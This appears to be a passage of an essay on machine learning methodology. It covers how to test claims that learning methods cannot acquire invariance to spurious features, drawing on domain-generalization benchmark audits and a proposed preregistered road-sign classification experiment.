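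*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a condition for a useful test: the spurious correlation must reverse in the test environment, or become much weaker relative to the noise. Then models that do better on familiar data do not consistently do better on new data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, audited leading benchmarks and found that in most of them, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data still rise together. They conclude that these benchmarks are probably unsuitable for measuring reliance on spurious features. DomainBed's main result, that ordinary training matched specialised methods, may therefore have arisen partly because many of the datasets did not penalise the reliance on spurious features that those methods were meant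 to correct.

Averages can also hide images on which the fault matters. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared thousands of models on wildlife photographs from an unfamiliar location. Across models, the correlation between accuracy on photographs from familiar locations and accuracy on those from the unfamiliar one was 0.89. On a subset of up to 1,000 photographs, about 16% of the total, it was −0.77, so models that did better on familiar locations tended to do worse on these photographs. With chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 overall and −0.60 on a subset containing 77% of the images.

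An algorithm searched for the subsets with the lowest correlation, so some negative values are unsurprising. But the researchers checked these subsets on models that were not used in the search, and random subsets kept the positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong gave a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the result either. The method still does not show which feature caused the failures. Testing the limit claim requires a known feature that experimenters can vary independently.

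### Controls for a fair test

If a constraint improves a model, any equally strong constraint might have helped as much. A control group should therefore receive an equally strong constraint that encodes the wrong invariance, as in Adly's experiment with misplaced rotations. Another of Adly's groups had no built-in symmetry but enough weight decay to limit the network about as much as the averaging did. All the groups used the same network of 1,185 parameters, so size could not explain the differences.

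The experiment also needs cases in which the feature matters. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, using examples in which a spurious cue was misleading, and then tested them on kinds of cue absent from the fine-tuning data. As the variety of cues in the fine-tuning data increased, both models became more accurate on the new kinds but less accurate on ordinary images without a misleading cue, a loss that testing only on the new kinds would have missed.

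Finally, the test should cover many features, chosen by someone other than the method's designer. A designer who tests a single feature may, even unintentionally, pick one that the method's defaults handle well.

### A protocol for one image task

Suppose the task is to report the maximum speed that a road sign sets for a car, or "none" if it sets no maximum. A program draws the training images, so the experimenters know the value of every feature. The speed signs vary in printed number, size and position, but all have red borders and stand in clear daylight. The examples labelled "none" are other red-bordered signs. All networks start from random weights, except those in one pretrained comparison group.

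The designers submit their methods in final form. An independent panel then chooses ten pairs of changes to the speed signs, using the highway code to decide which change in each pair cancels the maximum. The two changes look similar and alter about the same number of pixels, so a network gains nothing by simply reacting to larger changes. The panel also removes any training image that already contains one of the changes. Three of the pairs might be:

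| Harmless change | Change that cancels the maximum |
|---|---|
| The shadow of a post falls diagonally across the sign | A diagonal bar marks the end of the limit |
| Evening light gives the sign a blue tint | The sign is a blue disc, which sets a minimum speed in much of Europe |
| An advertisement hangs below the sign | A plate below the sign restricts it to lorries |

A method gets a pair right if the network keeps its answer for at least 95% of images after the harmless change and switches to "none" for at least 95% after the other change. A network that either ignores everything new or reacts to everything new gets no pairs right. A method with no information about which change matters has at most an even chance on each pair. If the pairs are independent, its chance of getting at least nine of the ten pairs right is at most 11/1,024, or about 1.1%.

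The table shows what the two forms of the limit claim predict for each group of networks.

| Group | Strong form predicts | Weak form predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, and any new method that uses only the training images | No invariance to any of the changes | No more pairs right than chance allows |
| Designer builds in invariance to the harmless changes through the architecture or a penalty | No invariance | Invariance to the harmless changes |
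| Designer does the same for the cancelling changes by mistake | No invariance | Invariance to the cancelling changes, and wrong answers |
| Web-pretrained network, then the same training images | No prediction, because pretraining may have varied the features | Success is possible, using information from pretraining |
| Training images include all 20 changes with correct labels | Success is possible | Success is possible |

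The last group is a check on the experiment. If these networks fail too, the task may be too hard for them, and failures in the other groups would be weak evidence for the limit.

Invariance to a single harmless change in any of the first three groups would refute the strong form. Designs such as averaging over rotations have already refuted it this way.

To refute the weak form, a method in the first group would have to get at least nine pairs right, then do so again on a different task with new pairs from a different panel. A method that ignored all 20 changes would be right about the harmless ones only by luck. Weight decay would probably ignore them all if each change had its own input, since it treats all unused inputs alike. Success that disappeared with a new random seed or a different coding of the images would also suggest luck. If every method in the first group failed, that would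 support the weak form but not prove it, because someone might later invent a better method.

To test a perfectly correlated feature, experimenters can draw every 50 speed-limit sign in a town and every 100 sign on an open road. They then use the same method to train two classifiers, one to read the sign and one to name the type of road. Both tasks use the same training images, and the labels differ only in name. A method that uses only the images and their grouping into two classes must produce the same classifier for both tasks. When the test images swap the backgrounds, each answer is right for exactly one task, so the two accuracies add up to 100%. A total clearly above 100% shows that the method received information about which task it was doing.

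### Keeping the weak form open to refutation

No experiment could refute the weak form on the two-task test, because the total of 100% follows from logic. Whether the weak form holds for the tasks people actually set is an open question. Bars and shadows might differ in some general way that lets a learner separate them without training on either. The weak form would then be false for real tasks, even though no method can succeed on every imaginable task.

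Defenders of the limit could avoid that conclusion by attributing every success to hidden knowledge. If a method got all ten pairs right, they might point out that engineers had developed its architecture through years of work with photographs, or that its optimiser happened to favour the right features. Every learner needs an inductive bias, so such an explanation is always available, and no result could then count against the limit.

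Experimenters can avoid this problem by listing the outside sources before the experiment and describing how they will exclude each one. For the road signs, the list would contain pretraining data, test images used for tuning, altered copies of the training images, input codes chosen for these changes, and any knowledge of the panel's choices. The architecture and optimiser would count as part of the method, because the designers fixed them before the panel chose anything. If a method then succeeded twice with every listed source excluded, the weak form would have failed. Critics could propose another source for the next experiment, but could not use it to dismiss a result they had already seen.

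The scoring rule, like the list, needs to be fixed before the experiment. Adly wrote down in advance what would count as evidence against the hypothesis, but changed the main measure after a first analysis showed that the original could not test the prediction. Adly disclosed the change, called the study exploratory and left confirmation to a replication with a registered plan. In the road-sign experiment, the 95% threshold and the requirement of nine pairs would have to be public before anyone trained a network.
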